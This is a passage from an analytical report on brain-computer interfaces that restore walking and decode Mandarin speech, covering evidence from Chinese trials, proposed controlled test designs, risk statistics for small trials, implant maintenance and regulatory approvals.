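Timing is a problem for the theory. A natural command reaches the legs in well under a tenth of a second, but the Lausanne decoder could take about a second, so the two signals would overlap only if the person kept trying throughout the step. A faster decoder might therefore lead to more recovery as well as smoother walking, but no published experiment in people has compared different delays.

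Animal experiments offer some support for the idea that brain control improves recovery. Sivan and colleagues describe an experiment in which Capogrosso and colleagues used brain signals to control spinal stimulation in monkeys and restored weight-bearing steps. It showed that the link could work but didn't show that it improved recovery. In *Brain-controlled modulation of spinal circuits improves recovery from spinal cord injury* (2018), Bonizzato and colleagues tested recovery in rats with severe spinal cord injuries. The rats' brain activity continuously adjusted the strength of the pulses that lifted the leg. The rats could walk over ground and climb a staircase, and in the long term they recovered faster and further than rats given continuous stimulation.

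The rat experiment is the best evidence for the theory, but the two kinds of stimulation it compared differed in timing as well as in whether the brain controlled them. Brain-controlled stimulation rose and fell with each step, while the other kind stayed on all the time. A timer or motion sensor that varied the pulses at the right moments might have produced the same benefit.

A human experiment on the arm has the same weakness. Gadot and Lu describe a 2025 preprint about one person with a neck injury and no movement below it. After a single session, stimulation triggered by a brain implant had done more than continuous stimulation to improve grip and strengthen the measured connection from brain to muscle. It remains uncertain whether the brain signal contributed to this or whether intermittent pulses alone would have had the same effect.

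### A test that could settle the question

The most direct test would use patients who already have both implants. Each would walk under three conditions, in random order: with stimulation controlled by the decoder, with the same stimulation on a preset timer, and with no stimulation. The harness, walking aid, amount of rest and any help from the exoskeleton would stay the same.

If the preset condition delivers pulses in a steady rhythm, the patient can learn to attempt each step on the beat, and intention and stimulation will coincide anyway. A better control would replay the pulses from one of the patient's earlier sessions, so that the muscles receive the same number of pulses at the same strength, but not linked to the patient's current attempt to step. The patient should wear a harness, because the replayed pulses could move a leg unexpectedly. A fourth condition with motion sensors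 would be worth adding, because if the sensors worked equally well, that patient would not need brain surgery.

Patients can usually feel stimulation, so they would know when it was off, and they might also notice when the pulses did not match their intentions. *Study design considerations in clinical trials testing transcutaneous stimulation* (Guest and Moritz, 2026) examines how hard it is to create a convincing sham even for stimulation through the skin, and proposes alternative designs. Assessors are easier to blind because they can score videos without knowing the condition, as the physiotherapists in Lausanne did.

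The measurements should include walking speed over 10 metres, distance in two or six minutes, the WISCI II level, the number of failed steps and the share of body weight that the harness carries. *Effect of epidural spinal cord stimulation combined with personalized neurorehabilitation* (Wan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes the next Singapore trial, which will enrol 15 people and use several of these tests. Each participant will be tested at the start, after four weeks of rehabilitation, and again after surgery but before the main training begins. These repeated baselines are a good model for other teams. However, the trial has no comparison group, and participants will have only eight one-hour sessions before surgery, against about 120 sessions afterwards, so it cannot show what the later training would have achieved without stimulation.

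A test in one patient could provide strong evidence about whether the decoder helps immediately. Suppose the patient makes five walks with the decoder and five with replayed pulses, in random order. If the decoder made no difference, the chance that the five walks with the decoder would be the fastest is 1 in 252. Repeating the test in several patients would show whether the result holds for others.

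Testing for lasting recovery needs a different design, because a patient who improves during one month of training carries that improvement into the next. Researchers would have to randomly assign each patient to several months of either decoded or preset stimulation, with equal hours of the same training. They would then examine everyone with all the devices off, and again some months after training ends. The examination should include AIS grade, leg strength, feeling and walking.

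*Epidural Stimulation and Resistance Training (REST-SCI) for Overground Locomotion* shows that random assignment is possible with implants. Twenty people with grade A or B injuries train in an exoskeleton. One group starts stimulation earlier than the other and also does resistance training, so a difference between the groups could come from either treatment. A trial of a brain interface should change only the source of the control signal between groups.

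The Chinese reports supply a few parts of such a test:

| Part of the test | What the Chinese teams have reported |
|---|---|
| Stimulation with and without decoding | Fudan's first two patients could still step with weak stimulation after the team switched the decoding off; no measurements |
| No stimulation | Some Fudan patients could control some muscles; no report of walking |
| Random order and blinded assessors | Not reported |
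| Standard walking tests | Not reported; a few distances, without times |
| Examination with the device off | Xuanwu's patient improved from grade A to C, but the reports do not state whether his devices were off |
| Proof that ordinary rehabilitation had stopped helping | Xuanwu requires two months without a significant gain |
| Comparison group without a brain interface | None within a trial; Xuanwu's ten-person trial could partly fill the gap |

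Fudan's test with the decoding off is the closest to what is needed. The team could repeat it and measure whether the steps become slower, weaker or harder to start. This would require no further surgery if the implants in its four patients still work.

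## How decoding steps differs from decoding speech

On 26 November 2026, a team in Shanghai announced that a woman who could barely make herself understood was now communicating through brain implants, with more than 95% of the characters correct. Speech decoders and walking decoders both usually decode attempts to move muscles, which for speech are those of the jaw, lips, tongue and larynx (the voice box), and both turn brain signals into probabilities. But a speech decoder has to choose among far more outputs, and it can use knowledge of the language to correct its mistakes.

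### From brain activity to a sentence

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, describe one Mandarin decoder in detail. The participant was a 43-year-old woman with epilepsy who could still speak. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital had placed 256 electrodes on the surface of her brain for 13 days to find the source of her seizures. The implant came from NeuroXess, a Shanghai start-up. The decoder worked in five steps:

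1. It measured activity between 70 and 170 hertz at each electrode, averaged over 50 milliseconds and updated every 10.
2. When a syllable began, it cut out one second of data, from 0.3 seconds before the start to 0.7 seconds after it.
3. Two neural networks processed this segment in parallel. One gave a probability for each of 394 syllables, and the other gave a probability for each of Mandarin's four main tones.
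4. The system combined the two results and listed the characters with each likely pronunciation.
5. A language model helped to choose the most likely sequence of characters.

The language model was a small one that estimated how likely each character was from the two before it. For each candidate, the basic calculation is

score = probability from the brain signals × probability from the language model

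In an example with invented probabilities, a person wants to say *wǒ yào hē shuǐ*, "I want to drink water". The decoder recognises the last syllable as *shui* but gives the correct third tone (*shuǐ*, "water") a probability of only 0.3, against 0.6 for the fourth tone (*shuì*, "sleep"). After "want to drink", the language model gives "water" a probability of 0.2 and "sleep" a probability of 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.06 for "water" and 0.00006 for "sleep", so the system chooses "water". Context can therefore correct a decoding error, but the same calculation can also replace an unusual sentence that the person meant with a more common one.

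In the real-time test, the language model raised the share of correct characters from 61.5% to 73.1% and lowered the speed from 56.7 to 49.7 characters a minute. The test used only five fixed sentences. If these total 26 characters, which would fit the percentages, the typical gain was three characters.

English decoders usually start from phonemes, the smallest units of sound, and combine them into words. One such system reached 99.6% accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of training, according to Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024).

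### What Mandarin adds

Mandarin has about 418 syllables, or 1,298 counting tones, but about 3,500 common characters and some 13,000 in total, so many characters sound the same. More than 20 are pronounced *jiā*, including those for "family", "plus" and "good". Even if a speech decoder identified every sound correctly, it would still have to use context to choose the right character.

Errors are also harder to detect in Mandarin than in English. Many English words contain enough phonemes that one mistake produces a non-word, which a language model can correct. A Mandarin character has only one to four phonemes, so a single mistake can easily produce another real syllable. Qian and colleagues therefore decoded whole syllables. *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language* describes a decoder that predicts the opening consonant, the rest of the syllable and the tone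 separately. In its best participant, it decoded a median of 71% of characters correctly, working offline on recordings from electrodes deep in the brain. It isn't clear yet which approach is better, because the teams used different electrodes, participants and tests.

Tone depends on pitch, which the muscles of the larynx control. The electrodes in Qian and colleagues' participant mostly missed the part of the motor cortex that controls the larynx, and the decoder identified 69.1% of tones, compared with 25% for guessing. It also identified 71.2% of syllables. If syllable and tone errors were independent, the decoder would get both right only about 49% of the time.

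The newer Shanghai system addresses this by adding a second recording site, so that one set of electrodes mainly records signals for articulation and the other mainly for tone. The second site is probably in or near the larynx area, although its location isn't given in the published descriptions. Lu Junfeng, who helped lead the new trial, was one of Qian's co-authors.

### Speech implants in Chinese trials

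The two-site trial has one participant so far, a 53-year-old former nursery teacher called Li. She has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that even her husband could follow only about a fifth of what she said. 江's *“我的生活有奔头了”，中国学者让渐冻症患者“说话”* (2026) reports that surgeons implanted the electrodes on 1 September, with 256 channels at each site. Li began with 500 everyday sentences and then moved on to saying whatever she wanted.

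*国内首例汉语双靶点脑机接口临床试验成功* (李 and 王, 2026) reports that Li was more accurate when she tried to speak aloud but faster when she recited silently. 江 gives only the higher speed, which a reader could wrongly combine with the higher accuracy. A large language model with tens of billions of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) uses context to correct the output. The team has not published a paper, and the news reports do not give the accuracy before this correction, so it is impossible to tell how much of the accuracy came from Li's brain signals. The team plans to include four people in the trial.

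NeuroXess reported an earlier result in January 2025, probably for the same woman as in Qian's paper. Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025) reported 71% accuracy on 142 syllables within five days. Qian's paper extended this to 394 syllables at about the same accuracy. But in the real-time sentence test, the system used a microphone to detect when she started speaking, so someone who had lost their speech could not use that version. The team has since developed a method that detects the start from brain signals.

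In May 2026 NeuroXess announced a decoding speed of 300 characters a minute in another epilepsy patient. Inside BCI notes that the company has not published this result. 李 and 王 report that ordinary speakers usually exceed 150 characters a minute, so the claim needs details of the decoding accuracy and the sentences used.

INSIDE, another Shanghai start-up, worked with Huashan Hospital on a large model trained on brain recordings. 魏 and 王 (2025), in *脑机接口中文解码实现临床突破*, describe an epilepsy patient with eight to ten electrodes deep in the brain. The patient read 54 characters aloud during 100 minutes of training, and the model recombined their sounds to cover nearly 2,000 characters. Xinhua's *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (2025) reports that the model was over 83% accurate on Mandarin "phonemes", but it must mean syllables, because it says Mandarin has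 more than 400 of them. Xinhua does not say how many people were tested.

Beinao-1, the implant that Xuanwu Hospital used in its walking patient, has also decoded speech. 吴 and 王 report that surgeons placed one over the speech area of a 67-year-old with ALS in March 2025. After three hours of training, the system recognised 34% of attempts at 62 common words. This later rose to 52%, while guessing would score less than 2%. The team planned to expand the vocabulary to more than 10,000 characters, but progress has been slow. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that it had reached nearly 100 words.

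A fifth system comes from Westlake Lingxi, a start-up in Hangzhou. *西湖大学走出的脑机接口团队 成功解码中文脑电波* (童, 2026) reports over 70% accuracy on single characters and over 50% on sentences of four to eight characters. At 70% per character, only 24% of four-character sentences would be entirely correct without help from context. The company may therefore be counting correct characters instead of whole sentences, or its language model may be correcting many errors.

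| System | Participant | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Characters a minute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-site trial | One woman, 53, with ALS | Any character | Over 95% aloud; over 90% silently | About 80 aloud; about 110 silently | 李 and 王 |
| NeuroXess | One woman, 43, with epilepsy | 394 syllables; five sentences in real time | 71.2% of syllables; 73.1% of characters with the language model | 49.7 | Qian and colleagues |
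| INSIDE with Huashan Hospital | One epilepsy patient described | Nearly 2,000 characters | Over 83% of syllables, in a test whose participants are not reported | Not reported | 魏 and 王; Xinhua |
| Beinao-1 | One woman, 67, with ALS | 62 words | 52% | Not reported | 吴 and 王 |
| Westlake Lingxi | Not reported | 407 syllables | Over 70% of single characters; over 50% on short sentences | 30 | 童 |

The best evidence of everyday use comes from English speech decoding. *瘫痪失语者独立使用脑机接口近两年* (张, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used an implant from the University of California, Davis, at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. In structured tests with a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words, the system decoded over 99% of words correctly. No Chinese speech or walking system has a comparable published record of home use.

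### The two tasks side by side

| | Walking | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Brain area | The leg areas, at the top and on the inner faces of both halves of the brain | Mainly the lower part of the motor cortex, on the outer side |
| Electrodes | 64 in use in Lausanne; 15 in California | 128 to 512 in the Chinese systems that report a number of channels |
| Training data | Five minutes in California; 30 attempts with each leg and three minutes of rest in Lausanne | About nine hours for NeuroXess; 100 minutes for INSIDE |
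| Possible outputs | Two or three | About 400 syllables, or 1,298 with tone |
| Timing | The command has to match the movement of the body | The system can wait for more of the sentence |
| Feedback | The person may not feel the legs or the floor | The person sees the text or hears a synthetic voice |
| Cost of an error | A missed step, a stumble or a fall | A wrong word, which the person can usually correct |

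Speech systems need detailed recordings because many syllables differ only in small movements of the tongue or lips. The NeuroXess electrodes were 3 millimetres apart, or about 11 per square centimetre, while the Lausanne recorders had about three electrodes per square centimetre. Speech implants can record from only one side of the brain, and both of Li's are on the left. A walking system that distinguishes the left leg from the right benefits from recording on both sides.

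Much of the difference in training time comes from the number of outputs. Qian and colleagues recorded 130 syllables at least 60 times each and 264 at least 30 times each, more than 15,000 readings in total. Accuracy rose from 20.4% with five repetitions of each syllable to 55.6% with 20. Adding syllables reduced accuracy only slightly if each had enough repetitions. A decoder with two or three outputs reaches the same number of repetitions per output in minutes. Lim and colleagues could calculate their walking model in one or two minutes on an ordinary computer, or in 20 to 30 minutes on the small device itself.

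The difference in scale can be measured in bits. Choosing among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits:

- three leg states (rest, left step, right step): log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits
- 400 syllables: log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits
- 1,298 syllables with tone: log₂ 1,298, or about 10.3 bits

Speech at 110 characters a minute could carry up to about 1,140 bits a minute, compared with about 95 for walking at 60 steps a minute. The real figures are lower because some options are much more likely than others. During steady walking, for example, the legs alternate, so the main choice at each step is whether to continue or stop, which carries at most one bit.

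Xu's *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface* describes a 28-year-old man with a high spinal cord injury who used a NeuroXess device to control a cursor at 5.2 bits a second. In principle, that is enough to choose among rest, left and right more than three times a second. The problem for walking decoders is instead being right almost every time, with little delay, while the person is moving.

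Speech decoders are not necessarily faster than step decoders. Qian and colleagues' system needed data from up to 0.7 seconds after a syllable began, so it could not identify the syllable before then. NeuroXess had earlier reported a delay of under 100 milliseconds per character, and 吴 and 王 give a similar figure for Beinao-1, but both of these shorter figures probably cover only the computing time after the data have arrived. A delay of a second is tolerable in conversation. A speech decoder can also revise a word when the next one makes the meaning clearer, which is not possible with a step once the foot has moved.

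People also move and talk at the same time, so a decoder for one has to work despite brain activity for the other. Science and Technology Daily's *单个脑机接口装置同步解码言语与手势* (2026) reports an experiment at the University of California, San Francisco, with three people whose limbs and vocal tracts were paralysed. A single implant picked up signals for speech and for gestures such as nodding and shrugging. The brain areas for speech and gestures partly overlap, and decoders trained separately can interfere with each other. Training on both kinds of data reduced errors. The experiment did not include walking, but it supports the Lausanne group's decision to include talking and hand movements in its calibration.

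### What one error costs

If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or about 36%

To have a 95% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, a person would need about 99.7% accuracy per step. One patient in Hangzhou reportedly walked 200 metres, which would take 400 steps of half a metre each. At 99.7% accuracy, the chance of completing that distance without an error would be about one in three. These figures treat errors as independent, which is unlikely in practice because errors may cluster, for example when the person is tired or distracted.

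In speech decoding, a 20-character message at 95% accuracy per character also has only a 36% chance of being perfect, but it contains just one wrong character on average. The language model may correct the error, the listener may guess the meaning, or the speaker may try again. In the Davis study, 92% of the man's sentences were "mostly correct" or better, and he went on using the system almost every day.

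Context offers less protection against decoding errors when decoded speech controls a machine. Qian and colleagues' participant operated a robotic arm with spoken commands of one to three characters. The decoder got 78.3% of the characters right but only 54.0% of the commands, because every character in a command had to be correct. Context helps little when either of two commands, such as "left" and "right", would make sense.

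Walking systems also use context. The Lausanne system applies smoothing, and the California system alternates the legs automatically. These rules can correct a brief error or a wrong leg, but they cannot detect that the person has just decided to stop at a kerb. That information has to come from the person's brain signals or another input, such as a button.

The consequences of a decoding error also depend on the type of error and how the person is supported. If the decoder misses an attempt to step while the person is standing with a frame, the person can usually try again. An unwanted step, or a late one after the person's weight has shifted, is more likely to cause a fall. A harness can prevent the fall, so patients can train with a decoder that would be unsafe at home. The 52% accuracy that let Beinao-1's speech patient communicate in simple ways would be far too low for walking without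 such protection.

### Do large language models help people walk?

No published walking decoder appears to contain a large language model, so there is no evidence that these models help people walk. The Chinese walking teams refer to "AI", but that term covers many methods besides large language models.

Recent research on walking uses small, specialised neural networks. Sarkar, Prasad and Contreras-Vidal (2026), in *A 2-Block Architecture for Real-Time EEG Gait Decoding*, divide walking into standing, starting, continuing and stopping. Their network, which tracks how the EEG signal changes over time, processed the data in an average of 70.5 milliseconds. But its success rate for starting to walk was only 55.3% when the exoskeleton assisted and 52.7% when the movement was voluntary. A faster or larger computer would not help if the scalp signal contains too little information.

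A large language model learns which words tend to follow one another, but a sequence of steps contains no words. The model's size would also be a disadvantage. The one in the two-site speech trial has hundreds of thousands of times as many parameters as the Lausanne decoder. A speech system can send text to a larger machine and wait for the result, but a walking system should keep working if the connection fails.

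A language model could help indirectly by interpreting spoken requests such as "take me to the door and stop". But most people with a spinal cord injury can speak, so a microphone would be simpler and probably more accurate than a speech implant. The person would still need a quick and reliable way to start and stop each movement.

Large models trained on brain signals, called foundation models, are a more plausible source of help. They learn general patterns from many recordings, and researchers then adapt them to one person or task with a smaller amount of new data. *Foundation Model‑Driven Paradigms in Brain‑Computer Interface Encoding and Decoding* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach. INSIDE's model is a foundation model of this kind, although Xinhua compares it to ChatGPT. Mao Ying, the president of Huashan Hospital, expects the model to help with "motion analysis" as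 well as language. The hospital's partner companies can train their own models on a shared set of brain recordings called iBrain. Neither Mao nor INSIDE has reported a result for walking.

Qian and colleagues suggest that researchers could build a shared model for speech by mapping each person's electrodes onto a standard brain atlas, training one model on everyone's data and then adjusting it for each new patient. This could shorten training and improve accuracy. Shorter training would matter less for walking with an implant, since calibration already takes only minutes, but it could matter more for EEG caps. *EEG2GAIT* (2025), which describes another neural network for walking, notes that the model has to be trained for each person and that it was trained on data from people who were actually walking, not imagining it.

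A shared model might be most useful for preventing false steps. Data from many people standing, talking, coughing or shifting their weight could train a decoder to ignore activity that a short calibration misses. The same data might also help a decoder cope with the change in signals that Fudan's team found between sitting and standing. Suitable data is hard to find because surgeons rarely place electrodes over the leg area and few paralysed people have been recorded while trying to walk.

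Researchers could test whether a shared model improves step decoding by training two decoders for the same person, one from scratch and one starting from the shared model. They would set both to the same delay and count missed steps and false steps per hour of standing. A higher score on Mandarin syllables would not show whether the shared model improves step decoding.

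## Safety, upkeep and approval for sale

A false step is only one way these systems can hurt a patient. Surgery can cause bleeding or infection, electrodes can move, and a signal that took months of training to use can fade. The public accounts of the Chinese walking trials contain no list of adverse events, no statement that none occurred, and no description of how the teams looked for them.

### From the operation to removal

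Fudan's and Xuanwu's patients have surgery on both the head and the spine. An electrode pushed into the brain can tear a blood vessel. In *China has approved the world's first invasive brain-computer chip* (2026), Avinash Singh, a BCI researcher in Sydney, says an implant resting on the dura carries a lower risk of bleeding, scarring and long-term signal loss than one that penetrates the cortex. By that reasoning, Fudan's electrodes are riskier than Xuanwu's film, although Fudan's operation is much shorter. At the spine, a blood clot outside the dura can press on the cord. This is most serious for patients with incomplete injuries, who could lose their remaining feeling or movement.

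Jia Fumin told Fudan University that he was anxious about complications the night before the first operation. He said surgical damage stays "within the controllable range" but gave no complication figures.

Infection can start during the operation or later. Antibiotics often fail to clear bacteria that have settled on an implant, so surgeons may have to remove the device. Beinao-1 has no wire through the scalp, which removes one route for bacteria to enter.

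Electrodes at the spine and in the head can also shift after surgery. The brain moves slightly inside the skull, which injures tissue around an electrode and makes the signal drift (Yang, Liu and colleagues, *Review of Recent Advances in Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, 2026). Softer materials reduce the problem.

Even an electrode that stays in place may record less over time. The body reacts to it as a foreign object and surrounds it with scar tissue, which weakens the signal. Nearby neurons may die, and individual channels may fail one after another. Recalibrating the decoder helps while enough channels still work. Once too few remain, the patient would notice more missed steps or longer delays before each step.

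Zhao Jizong, a neurosurgeon who oversees the clinical testing of Beinao-1, considers this the main unsolved problem. In Science and Technology Daily's interview *中国科学院院士赵继宗* (2026), he proposes judging an implant after three years and again after five. At three years, doctors should know whether it is safe and whether the patient can control it. At five, the signal should still be stable, with no lasting serious immune reaction. He cites a Dutch patient with ALS whose implant worked well for five years, then declined from the sixth until it could hardly decode anything. ALS destroys nerve cells in the motor cortex, so the disease may have caused some of the decline. A person with a spinal cord injury might keep a usable signal for longer.

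A fault in the decoder, the radio link or the stimulator could cause unwanted stimulation, which might make a leg kick while the patient is sitting in a wheelchair. Pulses that reach the wrong part of the cord might also change blood pressure, since researchers have used spinal stimulation to raise it deliberately. Yang and colleagues note that implanted electronics must use very little power to avoid damaging tissue with heat. Fudan's planned unit would have to record, decode and stimulate within that limit.

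Falls are a risk with the EEG caps too. People who have not stood for years often have weak bones, and someone without feeling in the legs may not notice a fracture. The danger grows as patients move from a harness to frames and crutches. The Chinese teams have not published a count of falls or near-falls.

Removing or replacing an implant requires another operation, with many of the same risks as the first. Ma Yongjie of Xuanwu told Zhang and Liu that electrodes placed inside a blood vessel are harder to remove than those on the dura, because they may fuse with the vessel wall. Xuanwu is testing blood-vessel electrodes in other patients, not in its walking trial. Fudan has not said publicly how hard it would be to remove its electrodes from the brain.

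### What four patients can rule out

Suppose that none of Fudan's four patients had a brain haemorrhage. This would be good news for the four men, but it would reveal little about the next patient. If the true risk is *p*, the chance that *n* patients all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For four patients this gives about 53%. A complication that strikes every second patient would therefore still be compatible with a clean record.

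| Patients, none with the complication | Highest plausible risk (95% one-sided limit) |
|---|---|
| 3, the planned size of Xuanwu's trial | 63% |
| 4, Fudan's group | 53% |
| 32, the trial of a hand implant called NEO | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Adding Xuanwu's first patient to Fudan's four would reduce the limit only to 45%, and the two systems differ too much to combine their results with confidence.

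The real risk of most complications is probably far below these limits. Surgeons have long experience with related operations, and companies have sold spinal stimulators for chronic pain since 1968, according to Drew's *Abandoned*. That experience helps in estimating the risk of infection or bleeding at the spine, but is less useful for problems that arise when a paralysed person trains for hours a day with a brain implant and a stimulator working together.

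Zhang and Liu report one explicit safety result from Xuanwu, in the trial of electrodes inside blood vessels. None of the four comatose patients had a device-related adverse event. The 53% limit also applies to these patients. Surgeons could withdraw the electrodes about a minute after recording ended, so the result provides almost no evidence about safety over years of use.

### Beinao-1's hours and implants

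Beinao-1 has many more recipients than the walking trials. Yang counted seven implantations at the end of March 2026 in *Brain-computer interface enables mind over matter* (2026). Hua and Sun reported 16 in May, and Xinhua reported nearly 30 in June. By August the total had passed 40, according to Beijing Daily's *昌平持续打造脑机接口产业高地* (2026). If these counts are right, more than 30 of the recipients have had the implant for less than nine months.

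Beijing Daily also reported more than 100,000 hours of safe operation, an average of about 104 days for each of the 40 people. The longest any implant had been in place was just over a year and a half, and none of the implants will reach Zhao Jizong's five-year mark before 2030.

The reported hours probably include time when nobody was using the device. Hua and Sun gave a total of 55,000 hours in May, and Workers' Daily's *脑机接口* (2026) gave 70,000 about six weeks later. That is an increase of roughly 360 hours a day, or 12 to 22 hours per patient if there were 16 to 30 patients, which is longer than anyone would train. The totals are rough, though, since Xinhua reported 65,000 two days after Workers' Daily reported 70,000.

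StairMed, a Shanghai company that makes a different implant, reports time in the body separately from time in use. 第一财经's *阶梯医疗已累计完成42例长期植入* (2026) gives totals for the company's 42 recipients of more than 5,000 days (120,000 hours) in the body and more than 10,000 hours of brain control. By these figures, the recipients used their implants about 8% of the time. Time in the body is relevant to infection and scarring, and time in use to decoding errors and falls.

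The reports also do not define "safe", since they do not say which events would have interrupted the count. Even if 11.4 years had passed without a serious event, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 3 divided by 11.4, or 0.26 events per person per year. This calculation assumes a constant risk, but scarring gets worse with time, so many short periods cannot replace a few long ones.

Most of these people did not receive Beinao-1 in order to walk. Zhao Jizong describes all 40 as paraplegic patients with spinal cord injuries, but Hua and Sun and Beijing Daily say the group includes people with strokes and ALS, and one of the best-known recipients uses the implant for speech. Luo Minmin told Yang that "some of our patients can start walking", but the published accounts describe only one, at Xuanwu. The other recipients can provide evidence about surgery on the skull and how long the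 electrodes last, but not about how often a brain-controlled spinal stimulator causes a fall.

### Who looks after the implant

A person with an implant needs someone to adjust the software, replace worn parts and decide what to do when something breaks. The hospital and the manufacturers do this during a trial, but often stop when it ends. Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues write in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (2026) that participants in studies of neural implants routinely lose maintenance, programming, clinical follow-up and replacement hardware, even when the device has helped them. They argue for a guarantee of continued access.

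The manufacturer may also go out of business, as has already happened outside China, where Drew describes people left with implants that no company supports. Zhang and Liu report that the duty to maintain a device after its maker goes bankrupt is still unsettled in China. A neurologist at a leading hospital told them that patients ultimately bear the uncertainty of the technology, and that long-term responsibility for implants was a particular worry. Zhao Jizong, who is much closer to the industry, also says that China's technical standards and its legal and ethical rules for BCIs are still incomplete.

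Xuanwu's system is especially vulnerable to a supplier closing because it depends on several companies. If each of three suppliers had an independent 10% chance of closing within five years, the chance of at least one closing would be 27%. A surviving company could keep its own device running but might not be able to maintain the link between the devices. Fudan's plan for one implant would leave the patient dependent on a single start-up, Wiraxon.

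Zhao Guoguang, Xuanwu's president, compares BCIs to a moon landing and says the patient also has to return safely. Before the first operation, somebody should set aside money for repairs and removal. Another hospital should be able to obtain the software and technical documents if the company closes. The accounts of the Chinese walking trials do not mention such arrangements.

Competition could discourage such precautions. Ma told Zhang and Liu that local governments eager to build an industry may pressure hospitals and companies, and that some projects may shorten preclinical tests to keep up with the excitement. His own team spent more than three years on animal experiments before applying to study its blood-vessel electrodes in people.

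### What China has approved

China has approved an implanted brain interface for the hand. There is no report that it has approved one for walking.

The hand system, Neural Electronic Opportunity (NEO), comes from Neuracle, a Shanghai company. Its eight sensors rest on the dura, and the decoded signals control an air-powered glove. The National Medical Products Administration approved it on 13 March 2026 as a Class III device, the category with the strictest controls. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that Huashan Hospital led a trial in which all 32 patients improved at grasping. Gong (2026) writes in *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved* that the approval covers people aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp because of a spinal cord injury in the neck. It does not cover moving the legs or controlling a spinal stimulator.

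Doctors at Huashan issued the first prescription and implanted the device on 13 July (Fudan University, *World's First*, 2026). By mid-November, they and other doctors had written 12 prescriptions (脑机新声, *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人*, 2026).

Workers' Daily reported in June that regulators had also cleared a fully implanted, fully wireless device in Shanghai for sale. This is probably a mistake or a loose description of another regulatory step, because five months later 脑机新声 named only NEO as approved and listed several rivals' products, including NeuroXess's, as still in trials.

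Beinao-1 is the next candidate. Its maker has enrolled all the patients for its registration trial and plans to apply in early 2027. But Hua and Sun say the trial is for people with tetraplegia after a neck injury, who use the implant to control external devices. Any approval based on this evidence will presumably cover similar uses. Xuanwu's combination would need its own evidence. Its spinal stimulator is also a Class III device under the Chinese review guidance *植入式神经刺激器技术审评要点*, and approval of each part would not show that the parts are safe together.

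The regulatory status of the EEG systems is less clear. Zhao Jizong says that regulators usually treat EEG caps differently from implants, and hospitals already use the caps in rehabilitation. Permission to use a cap or an exoskeleton would not mean that regulators had accepted that the two together restore walking.

### The American "breakthrough"

In December 2025 Fudan University announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given Wiraxon's brain-spine interface a "Breakthrough Therapy Designation". The university's English article describes the designation as a way to speed up new drugs. *原创脑脊接口技术进入FDA“突破性疗法”通道* (周 and 殷, 2025), in the university's Chinese newspaper, gives the same explanation but then says the programme focuses on medical devices.

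The FDA has a separate scheme for devices, which it explains in *Breakthrough Devices Program*. Jia calls the brain-spine interface a Class III medical device, so Wiraxon almost certainly received the device designation and the university used the wrong name. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the FDA generally does not disclose whether it has granted a designation before it authorises a device, unless the company has made that public.

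The two Fudan articles also differ on what was first to receive the designation. The English one says Wiraxon was the first medical device group from China to do so, while 周 and 殷 claim only that its device was the first Chinese one of its type, which is easier to believe.

A designation under either name does not give a company permission to sell its product. A company can request the device version at any time before it applies for marketing authorisation. The device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meet at least one further criterion. The company then gets more advice and priority review, but it must still prove that the device is safe and effective. By the end of 2025, the FDA had granted 1,246 of these designations and authorised 185 of the designated devices, about 15%. Many of the others were still in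 development.

The Dutch company Onward Medical is a useful comparison because it has its own brain-spine system, ARC-BCI. NeuroNews International's *Onward Medical awarded US FDA Breakthrough Device designation for ARC-BCI system* reports that the designation was the company's tenth, when all its products were still experimental. The FDA later authorised one of those products, ARC-EX, which stimulates the spinal cord through the skin and has no brain implant.

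### What the price items leave out

In March 2025 China's National Healthcare Security Administration created price items for implanting a BCI, removing one, and fitting a non-invasive one. 字母榜 reports that provinces have since set guide prices of about 6,000 to 6,600 yuan (roughly $880 to $970) for implantation and about 960 yuan ($140) for non-invasive fitting. It gives no price for removal.

These fees are for medical services, and the items do not list the device, the months of training or any later repairs. A patient seeking to walk again would also need spinal surgery and a stimulator, and perhaps an exoskeleton. The total bill could therefore be much higher than the implantation price.

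字母榜 writes that patients can now use medical insurance for BCIs. A price item gives hospitals a standard way to charge for a service, but an insurer still has to agree to pay. Some insurers have begun to cover the approved hand implant, and 脑机新声 reports that Shanghai's supplementary scheme, 沪惠保, now includes Neuracle's product. Neuracle told China Daily that it would try to lower its manufacturing costs (*Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod*, 2026). Families would still have to pay for training, maintenance and care after surgery, and 脑机新声 identifies these costs as a barrier even for a device already on sale.
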